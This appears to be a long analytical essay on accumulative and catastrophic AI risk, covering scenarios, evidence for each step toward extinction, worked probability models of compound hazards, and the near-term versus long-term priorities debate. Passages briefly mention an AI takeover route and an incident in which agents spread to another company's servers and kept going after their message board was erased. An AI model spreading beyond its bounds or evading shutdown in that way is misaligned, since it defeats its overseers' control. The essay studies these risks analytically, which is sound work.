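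Decisive risk comes from a single AI system that can reach almost everything and accelerates in one direction. Accumulative risk comes from many ordinary AI systems that each affect only part of society, and the damage builds more gradually as their effects interact. The two can overlap. Bales's takeover route, for example, ends in a decisive event, but the conditions for it accumulate beforehand.

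Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. This involves tracing how a disturbance begins, spreads through connections and grows through cascades or feedback, and whether it pushes the whole system past a threshold into a different state. She applies this method to the economic, political and military systems and illustrates it with a thought experiment called MISTER, which stands for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

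In the scenario, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Fabricated media have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Blackouts bring down financial markets that were already unstable, and riots follow. People no longer trust official information, which makes order harder to restore. Governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

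Bales describes his work as a middle ground between her abstract systems analysis and her concrete story. He looks for social mechanisms, such as exhausted institutions, that could operate in many different stories and that historians or social scientists can investigate. Her approach is more useful for showing how a failure in one system might reach another, and his for explaining why people would fail to stop it. MISTER ends in a collapse after a trigger, whereas two of Bales's routes end with a society that still functions but is under the wrong control.

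Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that the modern world is far more connected than any earlier civilisation, and points to how quickly Covid disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. This example supports her claim about how harm spreads, but not her claim about its permanence, since world output fell by about 3 per cent in 2020 and passed its earlier level the next year. Connections also let countries help each other, for example by sharing vaccines or lending money.

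The other objection is that accumulating risks are too complex to predict. She replies that complexity is a reason to build better monitoring, and calls for computer simulations. That seems right, but monitoring requires knowing what level of damage is dangerous, and she leaves setting those thresholds to later work. Until someone sets them, the hypothesis is hard to test, because any run of bad years could count as early accumulation.

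### Evidence for every step

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) divide a possible path to catastrophe into steps and require separate evidence for each: an initial failure, its spread, the failure of attempts to stop it, damage on the scale of civilisation, and the failure of survivors to preserve or rebuild what matters. Good evidence for an early step does not show that a later one would follow.

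Real evidence currently covers mostly the early steps. The attack on Hugging Face is strong evidence for the first two, some evidence for the third and almost none for the rest. The initial failure happened and spread to another company's servers. Erasing the agents' message board did not stop it, which is the kind of problem Sienicki and Sienicki warn about when they distinguish stopping a component from stopping the process it belongs to. But the damage OpenAI has reported was limited, and no essential service failed across a country.

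An analyst also has to check whether the barriers between steps share a cause of failure. If an alarm system, an emergency team and a backup control room all communicate over one network, for example, a network failure could compromise all three.

When people depend on an AI system, stopping it can cause harm even if someone has the authority and a working switch. If a hospital no longer has staff who can read its scans, switching off the AI that reads them will harm patients. Managers may therefore delay switching it off, and the original failure may spread in the meantime.

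### Why extinction needs its own argument

The final step, from catastrophe to extinction, is the hardest to support. Even a catastrophe that killed 99.9 per cent of the world's people would leave about 8 million alive. They would live in many places, some far less dependent on electricity and international trade than others. Anyone who argues that combined harms could cause extinction therefore has to explain what would kill the people who survived the collapse of governments and markets, and why they could not adapt.

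Sienicki and Sienicki treat three endpoints separately: extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose all realistic means of regaining influence over their future. Anyone predicting irreversible collapse has to explain why survivors could never rebuild. If a country has not recovered after 20 years, its collapse has been long but may not be permanent. Permanent disempowerment may happen without a disaster, so the evidence has to show whether people could still reverse the decisions they have delegated.

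They also separate the chance of a catastrophe from the chance that it leads to a permanent loss. The total existential risk is the product of these two chances, plus the chance of a permanent loss without that catastrophe. The last term covers gradual disempowerment, which an analyst who studies only disasters would leave out.

Without this separation, progress can look like a setback. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe, made up of a 9 per cent chance of a recoverable one and a 1 per cent chance of an unrecoverable one. New safeguards then prevent half of the recoverable catastrophes and none of the others. The chance of a catastrophe falls to 5.5 per cent, but the unrecoverable share of that chance rises from 10 to about 18 per cent. Someone who looked only at that share would think the world had become more dangerous, although the chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe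 is still 1 per cent and many fewer people are likely to die.

### Whether small accidents would give a warning

Vredenburgh argues in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* that, for accumulative risk, a serious but limited AI accident may not frighten governments into acting before anything worse happens, though people often hope it will. She compares this with banking, where banks held less and less cash in reserve over several decades, but one that ran short could borrow from another. Individual shortages therefore did not lead to stricter rules, and the system seemed robust until it had become too weak to absorb a shock.

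Vredenburgh also concludes that accumulative risk could continue even if AI stopped improving, because organisations would still be connecting existing systems to one another. She adds that caution about each decision separately may not prevent disaster. Fifty uses of AI that each add a one in 1,000 chance of disaster together add almost 5 per cent, yet no single use looks dangerous enough to refuse. Under the precautionary principle, one should avoid policies with a sufficient chance of very serious harm, but Vredenburgh points out that the principle does not settle whether to judge one decision or all of them together.

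The best reply is that fragile systems often do give warnings, which people then ignore. In 1998, ten years before the worst of the financial crisis, US regulators arranged a rescue of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management because they feared its failure would spread. Governments can also judge decisions together, as bank regulators do when they limit a bank's total borrowing without deciding whether each loan is dangerous. They could treat dependence on AI in a similar way. The 2008 crisis was severe, but the world recovered, and stricter rules for banks followed.

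Vredenburgh's practical suggestion still holds despite this reply. After the crisis, central banks widely used stress tests, which estimate how a bank would cope with a sudden shock. A similar test for AI would look for lost resilience directly, without waiting for an accident. For example, it could check whether a hospital can still work for three days without its AI tools.

### Whether resilience is enough

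Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, make the main case against treating AI as an exceptional danger. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to change how they work. Their overall approach to catastrophic risks is resilience, meaning that societies should get better at absorbing and adapting to harms they cannot predict. They also argue that drastic measures to control a hypothetical superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Restricting advanced AI to a few companies, for example, could concentrate power and create single points of failure. In a set of slides, Narayanan sums up their view of the world's readiness as "We have work to do but we're on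 track."

The possibility that harms will arrive slowly is a serious challenge to Bales and Kasirzadeh, because institutions could then recover between harms and learn from each one, and the harms would interact much less. Aviation and nuclear power became safer in roughly this way.

The strongest reply is that resilience depends on capacities that a polycrisis would damage. A government cannot adapt well if its agencies are overloaded and its citizens don't believe what it tells them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues make the related point that AI safety relies on working institutions to define "safe" and hold developers to that definition. Sienicki and Sienicki add that institutions have adapted in the past, but that this doesn't show they will adapt fast enough in a new case.

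Harm from misuse could also spread faster than useful applications. A hospital may need years to buy and approve an AI system, while criminals have no such process, as the 2026 thefts from South Korean lenders suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe what they consider the median outcome, without attaching probabilities to it. Even if they are right about the median, there could still be a worrying chance of something much worse.

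The two sides agree more about what to do than their titles suggest. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say they should have made it clearer that resilience also matters for more diffuse risks. Bales suggests protecting society's ability to deal with problems cooperatively, which is a form of resilience. They still disagree about whether resilience is enough without restrictions on AI itself. The answer depends heavily on how fast harms arrive, and none of these arguments establishes how fast that will be.

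### A checklist for a proposed chain

The attack on three power grids in Kasirzadeh's scenario is a useful test case because parts of it have precedents. In December 2015, hackers cut electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers restored it within about six hours, partly by operating equipment by hand. In April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in a blackout that investigators did not attribute to a cyberattack, and power was back almost everywhere by the next morning. Neither blackout led to a financial crash or a war.

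The table applies six questions to the scenario. An analyst should answer them in order, because a vague endpoint makes the later answers meaningless.

| Question | What a good answer contains | The attack on three grids |
|---|---|---|
| What is the endpoint? | One named outcome, such as mass death, irreversible collapse, permanent disempowerment or extinction | Irreversible collapse |
| Which steps has anyone observed? | A grade for each step, with the scale of the case behind it | Smaller attacks and large blackouts: observed without AI. A joint attack on three continents, and the path from blackout to world crisis: argued only |
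| What does AI change? | Evidence that AI makes a step more likely, faster or larger | Tests suggest that AI could run more intrusions at once, but AISI's test network had no active defenders |
| Which barrier must fail at each step? | Each barrier, and any shared cause that could disable several | Separate grids, manual controls and emergency supplies would all have to fail; shared control software could weaken more than one grid |
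| What could dampen the chain? | Defences, learning and outside help, considered as seriously as the harms | Defensive AI, repairs after earlier attacks, and aid from places that still have power |
| What would make recovery impossible? | A mechanism that lasts and reaches every group of survivors | Kasirzadeh mentions war and lost coordination, but does not explain why no region could ever rebuild |

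Even if the answer to the last question is weak, a month without electricity on three continents could kill a great many people, and the rest of the chain would be good reason to protect manual controls and emergency supplies. But the weak answer means that the scenario, as it stands, supports a claim about catastrophe much better than one about permanent collapse.

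## Calculating combined risk

A planner with a fixed budget may have to choose between preventing cyberattacks and hiring more nurses. That choice depends partly on how often a severe cyberattack and a severe outbreak would happen together, so it is not enough to judge that a chain of harms is plausible.

Suppose that in any year a region has a 0.10 probability of a severe cyberattack and a 0.05 probability of a severe outbreak. All figures for this region are invented.

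### The chance that both happen

If two events are independent and have annual probabilities of 0.10 and 0.05, the probability of both in the same year is 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, or one year in 200. The probability of at least one is 0.10 + 0.05 − 0.005 = 0.145. Subtracting 0.005 corrects for counting years with both events twice.

Analysts need evidence to treat two hazards as independent. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) warns them against assuming independence merely because they have no evidence of a link. An analyst who knows nothing about the link can still calculate bounds, using inequalities that the mathematician Maurice Fréchet proved in 1935. If the hazards have probabilities of 0.05 and 0.10, the probability of both is at most 0.05, because they cannot happen together more often than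 the rarer one happens. The lower bound is 0, because they might never coincide. The probability of at least one lies between 0.10 and 0.15.

If the planner is confident that neither event makes the other less likely, the lower bound on the probability of both happening rises to 0.005. The upper bound remains 0.05, ten times as high.

Now suppose the planner learns that the outbreak's probability is 0.15 in years with an attack, while its overall probability is still 0.05. The probability of both in the same year is then 0.10 × 0.15, or 0.015, three times the figure for independent events. The probability of at least one falls from 0.145 to 0.135 because the two events coincide more often, so someone who counted only the years with a disaster would think the region had become safer.

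These figures are consistent only if outbreaks are rarer in years without an attack, with a probability of about 0.039. This could happen if criminals prefer to strike during outbreaks. The probability of an attack would then be 0.30 in an outbreak year and about 0.09 in any other year.

Climate scientists divide the observed joint probability of two hazards by the probability expected if they were independent, and call the result the likelihood multiplication factor. In this region it is 3. *Global hotspots for the occurrence of compound events* reports high values for wind and hail in parts of North America, where severe storms probably cause both. The correlation between the attack and the outbreak is only about 0.15 even though the factor is 3, which is one reason to follow Ferson and colleagues' advice not to ignore small correlations.

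### When both events draw on the same capacity

Suppose two events each need 70 units of response, where a unit might be one team of nurses, and a region has 100 units. It can handle either event alone with 30 units to spare. If both happen at once, they need 140 units, and the region is 40 short.

The expected unmet need is the shortage multiplied by its probability, which is 40 × 0.005 = 0.2 units a year if the events are independent and 40 × 0.015 = 0.6 units if they are linked. Expected total demand is 10.5 units in both cases (70 × 0.10 plus 70 × 0.05), so a budget based on average demand would not reflect the increase in unmet need. If the events are linked, the region has no shortage in about 66 years out of 67 and is 40 units short in the other year, which the average of 0.6 does not show.

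The planner could add 20 units of capacity, which would halve the shortage and reduce expected unmet need to 0.3 units. Halving the attack's probability would have the same effect, provided that the outbreak's probability given an attack stays at 0.15. The probability of both would then be 0.05 × 0.15, or 0.0075, and multiplying that by the original shortage of 40 units gives 0.3. But preventing attacks also avoids the damage they do in years without an outbreak, which this measure doesn't count.

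The condition about the 0.15 is easy to overlook. If criminals time some attacks to coincide with outbreaks, and the new defences stop only the other attacks, the number of attacks could halve while the probability of an attack and an outbreak together stays at 0.015. Expected unmet need would still be 0.6.

The calculation also treats two events in the same year as simultaneous. If an attack disrupts hospitals for three weeks, an outbreak lasts 60 days and both start on random dates in the same year, the chance that they overlap is about 22 per cent. According to *Global multi-hazard risk assessment in a changing climate*, combining hazards as if they were independent is a useful first step but neglects their order and overlap. A careful planner would therefore estimate the probability of an overlap, which may be much lower than the probability of both events in one year.

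### When the attack causes the outbreak

In the example so far, attacks and outbreaks coincide more often, but the region has no more outbreaks than before. Triggering would add outbreaks. For example, an attack might disable a city's water treatment and cause an outbreak.

Suppose the outbreak's probability is 0.05 in years without an attack and 0.15 in years with one. Its overall probability is then 0.90 × 0.05 plus 0.10 × 0.15, or 0.06.

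| | Independent | Linked, with the same number of outbreaks | Triggering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak, if there is no attack | 0.05 | 0.039 | 0.05 |
| Outbreak, if there is an attack | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Outbreak overall | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Both events | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| At least one event | 0.145 | 0.135 | 0.145 |
| Expected total demand, in units | 10.5 | 10.5 | 11.2 |
| Expected unmet need, in units | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

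When attacks can trigger outbreaks, the probability of at least one event in a year is the same as if the two were independent, because every additional outbreak falls in a year that already has an attack.

The difference affects how much preventing attacks would reduce outbreaks. If attacks cause outbreaks, halving the attacks lowers the overall probability of an outbreak from 0.06 to 0.055, but if criminals merely choose to attack in outbreak years, halving the attacks prevents no infections. The planner can't tell which is true from a list of past years, and needs evidence about the mechanism, such as whether the disease came from the untreated water.

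### Choosing a tool

Analysts can study combined risk with simple grids, detailed computer models or written stories. The best choice depends on what they know and what they need to decide.

| Tool | What it needs | What it can answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction matrix | A judgement about each pair of hazards, in both directions | Which links deserve study | Gives no probabilities |
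| Event tree | A probability for each branch, given the earlier branches | How likely each sequence of events is | Handles feedback and shared causes badly |
| Bayesian network | A map of causes, and probabilities for each event given its causes | How a shared cause or new evidence changes the other probabilities | Needs many probabilities that nobody has measured |
| Simulation | Rules for timing, recovery and the use of capacity | How often capacity runs short, and for how long | Can hide assumptions about how the inputs vary together |
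| Narrative scenario | Knowledge of the people and systems involved | What could happen, and which preparations might help | A vivid story can seem more likely than it is |

An interaction matrix, such as the one Gill and Malamud made for natural hazards, is a grid with the same hazards listed down the side and across the top. For this region, one cell would cover the attack's effect on the outbreak and another the outbreak's effect on the attack. The planner could use the grid to identify both effects for investigation, but could not calculate the figure of 0.015 from it.

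An event tree starts with one event and branches at each event that might follow. This region's tree has four endings: both events (0.015), an attack alone (0.085), an outbreak alone (0.035) and neither (0.865). The probabilities must add up to 1, which makes some mistakes easy to catch. A fault tree starts with an outcome, such as the missing 40 units, and traces it back to its possible causes.

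*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) builds trees into a larger Bayesian network, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The network can include a shared cause. In this region, that could be a winter staffing shortage, with arrows to both the attack and the outbreak. The beta-factor method covers only the special case in which a shared cause disables everything at once.

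A Bayesian network can require many probabilities. An event with five possible causes, each present or absent, needs 32, one for each combination of causes. Murray and colleagues use a shortcut that needs one number per cause, but it assumes that the causes act independently. The network's arrows also cannot form a loop, so an analyst who thinks that unemployment and disinformation increase each other has to draw each round of that cycle as a separate set of events.

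These networks work well where there is plenty of data. *A Bayesian Network Method for Deaggregation* (2025) uses one to calculate how often tropical cyclones would push two coastal hazards past dangerous levels together, based on features such as a storm's size, speed and direction. Storm researchers have long records and physical models, which analysts of AI hazards lack.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, estimating the number of attackers, how often each would try, the chance of success and the damage. Nine human experts supplied estimates for one of the nine risk models, and the researchers used language models to simulate experts and produce estimates at a larger scale. The AI systems of the time increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine models. The researchers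 advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. They also do not claim that the method suits diffuse risks such as disruption of the labour market, so it cannot simply be extended to all five hazards.

A simulation of thousands of imaginary years could account for overlapping events by giving each attack and outbreak a date, tracking how many teams are busy, and counting the days on which the region runs short. But Ferson and colleagues point out that when analysts enter a correlation between two quantities, the software uses just one of the infinitely many ways the quantities could vary together with that correlation. Others may give much worse extremes.

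Narrative scenarios are most useful when nobody can list the possible outcomes. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that this is true of the most advanced AI, and proposes first writing structured accounts of plausible catastrophes and then trying to assign losses and probabilities to them. The Federation of American Scientists similarly considers several possible futures and looks for policies that would work across them.

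### Faults to look for

Multiplying the probabilities of steps in a long chain as if the steps were independent can produce enormous errors. If five steps each have an overall probability of 0.1, multiplying them gives a one in 100,000 chance that all five happen. But if each step after the first has a probability of 0.5 once the earlier ones have happened, the chance is one in 160. Each number in the product has to be the probability of that step given all the earlier ones.

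Even careful models leave out some links. In Murray and colleagues' model, each step of an attack depends on the steps before it, but they acknowledge that they don't link the chance of success to the number of attackers. If AI doubled the success rate and this attracted 50 per cent more attackers, successful attacks would triple.

A second fault is an interaction coefficient with no data behind it. An analyst who claims that a cyberattack makes an outbreak "1.5 times worse" should be able to name the cases or experiments that the 1.5 comes from. *A Public-Private Insurance Model for Natural Risk Management* (2020), a study of earthquakes and floods in Italy, includes a term for the damage when both strike the same building, but openly states that the term cannot be defined and that the damage could be larger or smaller than the sum of the separate damages. The paper argues that the sum is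 adequate because such events are rare. That may be reasonable for Italian houses, but in the region with 100 units of capacity, the rare joint event accounts for the entire shortage.

Some coefficients are impossible because the probability of two events both happening can't exceed the probability of either one. If an analyst claimed that the link made the two events 12 times as likely to coincide, the probability of both would be 0.06, which is higher than the outbreak's own probability of 0.05.

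Precise totals can also come from rough guesses. The expected unmet need of 0.6 units is the product of an attack probability of 0.10, an outbreak probability of 0.15 given an attack, and a shortage of 40 units. If the attack probability could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.20, the outbreak probability from 0.05 to 0.25, and the shortage from 30 to 60 units, then the expected unmet need could be anywhere from 0.075 to 3.0 units. Reporting only 0.6 would hide this fortyfold range.

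A narrow range is not reassuring if it comes from a poor source. In the cyber models, the simulated experts' estimates were less uncertain than the human experts' estimates, especially for more capable AI, where there is less evidence.

### Finding the input that changes the decision

Sensitivity analysis shows how changes in a model's inputs affect its results. It is most useful to a planner when it identifies which changes would alter the decision. Suppose the planner will pay for an option only if it reduces expected unmet need by at least 0.2 units a year, and can afford either 20 extra units of capacity or defences that halve the number of attacks. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

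| Input changed | Unmet need with no action | With 20 more units | With half the attacks | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | Either |
| Attack probability is 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 | Neither |
| Attack probability is 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Either |
| Outbreak probability given an attack is 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Neither |
| Outbreak probability given an attack is 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Either |
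| Both events together need 130 units | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.23 | Capacity |
| Both events together need 160 units | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.45 | Defences |
| Defences miss attacks timed to outbreaks | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 | Capacity |

The two probabilities determine whether the planner should buy anything, but not which option is better. That depends on how many units would be needed if both events happened together, and on whether the defences stop the attacks that matter most. Responding to both events could take 160 units if the loss of computers slows the treatment of infected patients, or 130 if the same teams can help with both emergencies.

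Reporting the value at which the decision changes also helps. With the other inputs unchanged, the spending is worthwhile if the probability of the outbreak given an attack is at least 0.10. Experts may find it easier to judge whether the true figure is above or below 0.10 than to estimate it exactly.

Changing one input at a time can miss combinations that would change the decision. With an attack probability of 0.05, neither option in the table is worth buying if the other inputs stay the same. But if the probability of an outbreak given an attack is also changed to 0.25, either option reduces unmet need by 0.25 units and is worth buying.

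*Sensitivity in risk analyses with uncertain numbers* (Ferson and Tucker, 2006) considers models whose inputs are ranges. Suppose the attack's probability is between 0.05 and 0.20, the outbreak's is between 0.02 and 0.08, and we don't know how the two are linked. Expected unmet need is then between 0 and 3.2 units. Learning that the attack's probability is exactly 0.10 would not narrow this range, because the upper bound comes from the outbreak's maximum probability of 0.08. Learning that the outbreak's probability given an attack is 0.15 would narrow it to between 0.3 and 1.2, so research on the link is much more useful than research on the attack's probability.

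For two events that either happen or don't, one number fully describes the dependence, so varying that number covers all the possible results. One number is not enough for quantities such as the size of an outbreak and the length of an outage. Ferson and colleagues show that varying the correlation between two quantities from −1 to 1 still leaves out some possible results.

### When to refuse a number

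A planner who knows roughly how likely each event is, but not how they are linked, should give a range for the combined risk. If every value in the range leads to the same decision, a more precise figure would not change it. If the decision changes somewhere within the range, the planner should say where and acknowledge that the evidence is not enough to decide.

For some questions even a range of probabilities is misleading. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, separates randomness from ignorance. In its example, someone has seen three sides of a die, and one has a star while the other two are blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the evidence in favour of rolling a star, called Belief, is 1/6. Up to four sides could have stars, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. Someone who had to give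 a single probability might say 1/3, by assuming that the unseen sides resemble the seen ones. The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures ignorance, and it disappears once all six sides are known.

Lohn thinks probability works reasonably well for cyber intrusions, which are common enough to provide statistics. He argues that it works poorly for existential risk from AI, because there is no record of repeated events and ignorance matters far more than chance.

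Lohn suggests dividing an expert's judgement into certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The probability is the first number divided by the sum of the first two. An expert who gives 0.25, 0.75 and 0 therefore has a probability of 25 per cent, and so does one who gives 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. A survey that collected only probabilities would record the same answer for both, even though the first expert claims to know a great deal and the second knows almost nothing. He therefore recommends also asking experts how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

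The planner could use these questions to assess the claim that the outbreak's probability given an attack is at least 0.10. Suppose an expert assigns 0.2 to evidence for the claim, 0.1 to evidence against it and 0.7 to ignorance. Belief is then only 0.2 and Plausibility is 0.9, so it might be better to pay for research first if the decision can wait, even though the claim's probability of about 67 per cent sounds like fairly good support for spending the money.

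Lohn acknowledges that the method also has serious problems. Different ways of combining experts' answers give different results. In one of his examples, two experts are 4.5 and 6 per cent certain of a catastrophe and mostly ignorant otherwise. If their evidence is independent, their combined Belief is 7.8 per cent. If they have read the same articles, a more suitable method gives 5.2 per cent. Assuming independence can therefore distort the evidence, just as it distorts the risk. Analysts also have more practice at estimating probabilities than Belief. The method's two extra questions are probably more useful than its arithmetic.

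Planners should not put a number on a combined risk when nobody can define the outcome or list the main ways it could happen. Kasirzadeh, for example, describes a path from an attack on three power grids to the irreversible collapse of civilisation, but does not explain the final step. Planners should present such a path as a scenario without a probability, then vary its details to see which preparations would help in most versions.

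## Dividing effort between near-term and catastrophic harms

A planner who refuses to put a number on a catastrophe still has to decide how much of this year's budget to spend preparing for it. Near-term harms, the ones that AI already causes or could cause with systems now in use, can change the case for that spending in four ways:

- They are evidence about future danger. The attack on Hugging Face did limited damage, but it showed how more capable agents might behave.
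- They use up response capacity. A hospital that is still recovering from ransomware has fewer staff to spare if an engineered disease arrives.
- They compete for attention and money. A health minister who pays to reopen a hospital this month can't spend the same money on a vaccine factory.
- They can justify measures that also help in a catastrophe. A hospital that buys a generator and practises with paper charts after a ransomware attack is also better prepared for a long failure of the power grid.

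### What preparation is worth

The expected benefit of preparing for a catastrophe is the probability of the catastrophe, times the loss it would cause, times the share of that loss the preparation would avert.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a catastrophe has a 1 per cent chance of happening and would kill a million people, and that preparation would avert 40 per cent of the deaths. The expected benefit is 0.01 × 1,000,000 × 0.4, or 4,000 deaths averted. Then several near-term harms weaken the country. The chance of catastrophe rises to 1.5 per cent, but tired staff and empty stores mean that the same preparation would avert only 30 per cent of the deaths. The expected benefit is now 4,500 deaths averted, so preparation has become more worthwhile even though it is less effective.

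If a slightly larger loss of capacity cuts the averted share to 0.2, the benefit drops to 3,000 and the result reverses. The break-even share is about 0.27, so a planner needs to know how much capacity the near-term harms have used up, as well as that they have made a catastrophe more likely.

It also matters whether a harm raises the danger or only reveals it. If an incident shows that the probability was 1.5 per cent all along and does not damage capacity, the averted share stays at 0.4 and the benefit is 6,000.

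To decide what to fund, the planner has to compare these figures with what the money could achieve elsewhere. If better cyber defences at hospitals would save 4,200 lives for the same price, they are a better purchase than preparation worth 4,000 lives, but preparation is the better purchase if it is worth 4,500.

### Existential risk factors

Near-term harms can also be worth preventing because they might make a catastrophe more likely. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord calls something an "existential risk factor" if it raises the chance of an existential catastrophe, whether or not it is one itself. His main example is war between great powers. Ord put the total existential risk over the next century at about one in six, and guessed that at least a tenth of it would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight. By that estimate, great-power war adds more than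 one percentage point of risk, at least ten times what he assigned to climate change directly.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) applies the idea of a risk factor to AI, arguing that the social and political effects of existing systems could magnify other existential risks. It proposes mechanisms but leaves measuring their effects to later research. A risk factor is similar to Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, but it doesn't have to build up slowly.

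In the invented example, near-term harms raised the chance of catastrophe by half a percentage point. If the effect is proportional, a programme that prevented a tenth of those harms would lower the chance by 0.05 percentage points, averting 500 expected deaths in addition to helping people directly. An analyst should count those 500 deaths, but direct preparation would avert 4,500, so reducing a risk factor is not necessarily the best way to prevent a catastrophe.

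### The dispute over priorities

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee considered apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers from cyberattacks, child abuse material and disinformation. The committee also said that nobody could rule out a catastrophe and that early-warning indicators were lacking. The article itself objects to wealthy countries setting the priorities, arguing that their talk of extinction attracts investment in the digital economy while people in poorer countries are harmed now.

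*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separately examines each part of the claim that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. Critics say, for example, that warnings of extinction increase hype and investment, which draws effort away from present harms. The paper argues that the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and that it probably caused the warnings too. Even if the warnings did bring in money, critics would still have to show that it came at the expense of work on present harms. The paper does concede that technology executives who resist regulation while advocating self-regulation could well distract from that work.

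People who prioritize preventing catastrophe argue from its scale. A one in 1,000 chance of human extinction in a given year amounts to about 8 million expected deaths, counting only people now alive. Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), also counts the people who would otherwise live in the future. Using a conservative estimate of their number, he calculates that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as saving a million lives. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, relies on the more modest principle that the greater the possible harm, the lower the probability at which people should take it seriously.

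Many people reject Bostrom's conclusion because they do not think that failing to create future people is comparable to letting living ones die. Nobody can measure a change in risk of a millionth of a percentage point, either. If the loss really is that large, any work that lowers the risk even slightly is enormously valuable, including near-term work such as keeping hospitals and courts running. The argument from scale is therefore a strong reason to care about extinction, but it doesn't help much in deciding which work reduces the risk most.

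A third group of writers looks for measures that serve both purposes. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), argue that the two research communities have much in common despite their disputes, since institutions and technical methods built for present systems will shape how people handle later ones. Prunkl and Whittlestone, in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), object to the labels because "long-term" can mean that a system is more advanced than today's, that its effects will last, that claims about it are uncertain, or that the harm is extreme. A harm often has some of these features without the others. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid, for example, could be extreme even if it used a system already on sale.

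Sætra and Danaher, in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (2023), recommend judging a risk separately from the politics around it. A company may have selfish reasons to warn of extinction, but those reasons are weak evidence of whether the warning is true. They worry that without better discussion, neither short-term nor long-term risks will get proper attention.

Some measures don't address both near-term and catastrophic harms. Retraining graduates who cannot find work is worth doing, and screening orders for synthetic DNA can help identify an engineered virus, but neither helps with the other problem. Where measures don't overlap, there is a real dispute over how to divide the money.

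### What the distraction experiments found

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction claim directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read headlines about its immediate harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about its benefits.

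The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports that headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but not less concerned about immediate harms. Participants worried more about the immediate harms in any case. Gilardi concludes that public debate should not be "either-or".

This is good evidence against the idea that individuals have a fixed amount of worry to distribute, but much weaker evidence about governments. A person can worry about two things without worrying less about either, but a legislature with time for one AI bill must leave something out, and a dollar can be spent only once. Reading a few headlines is also different from living through years of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open how institutions set agendas,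 award funding and direct regulators' attention.

The history of the UK AI Security Institute shows why the institutional question is hard. The government gave its forerunner £100 million in 2023, when ministers were talking about extinction. The institute's cyber tests now help people protect ordinary networks, so funding prompted by concern about catastrophe has also helped address near-term harm. But when the government renamed the institute in 2025, it also announced that the institute would not focus on bias, the kind of neglect critics had predicted. To find out which effect is larger, a researcher would need to compare budgets and legislative time in countries where warnings of catastrophe became prominent with those in similar countries where they did not.

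Concern about near-term harms may also draw attention to catastrophic ones. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI and report that public concern rises when the messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health, while warnings of extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation. The researchers work for advocacy, campaign and policy organisations and have a professional interest in which messages succeed. If they are right, someone seeking public support for preparing for catastrophes might do better to begin with harms people recognise in their own lives.

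### What people learn from near misses

A near miss is an event that could have ended in disaster but by luck did not. Psychologists have found that near misses often make people less careful. In an experiment by Dillon and Tinsley (2008), participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover on through a dust storm. Those who knew that earlier rovers had come through such storms were more willing to take the risk, although the earlier rovers' luck had not made the storm any safer.

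Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that, in scenarios about hurricanes and oil drilling, people took more risks after a near miss they saw as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions after one they saw as a disaster that almost happened. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) found a similar pattern in the records of US airlines from 1990 to 2007. The airlines improved after accidents and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without a clear warning.

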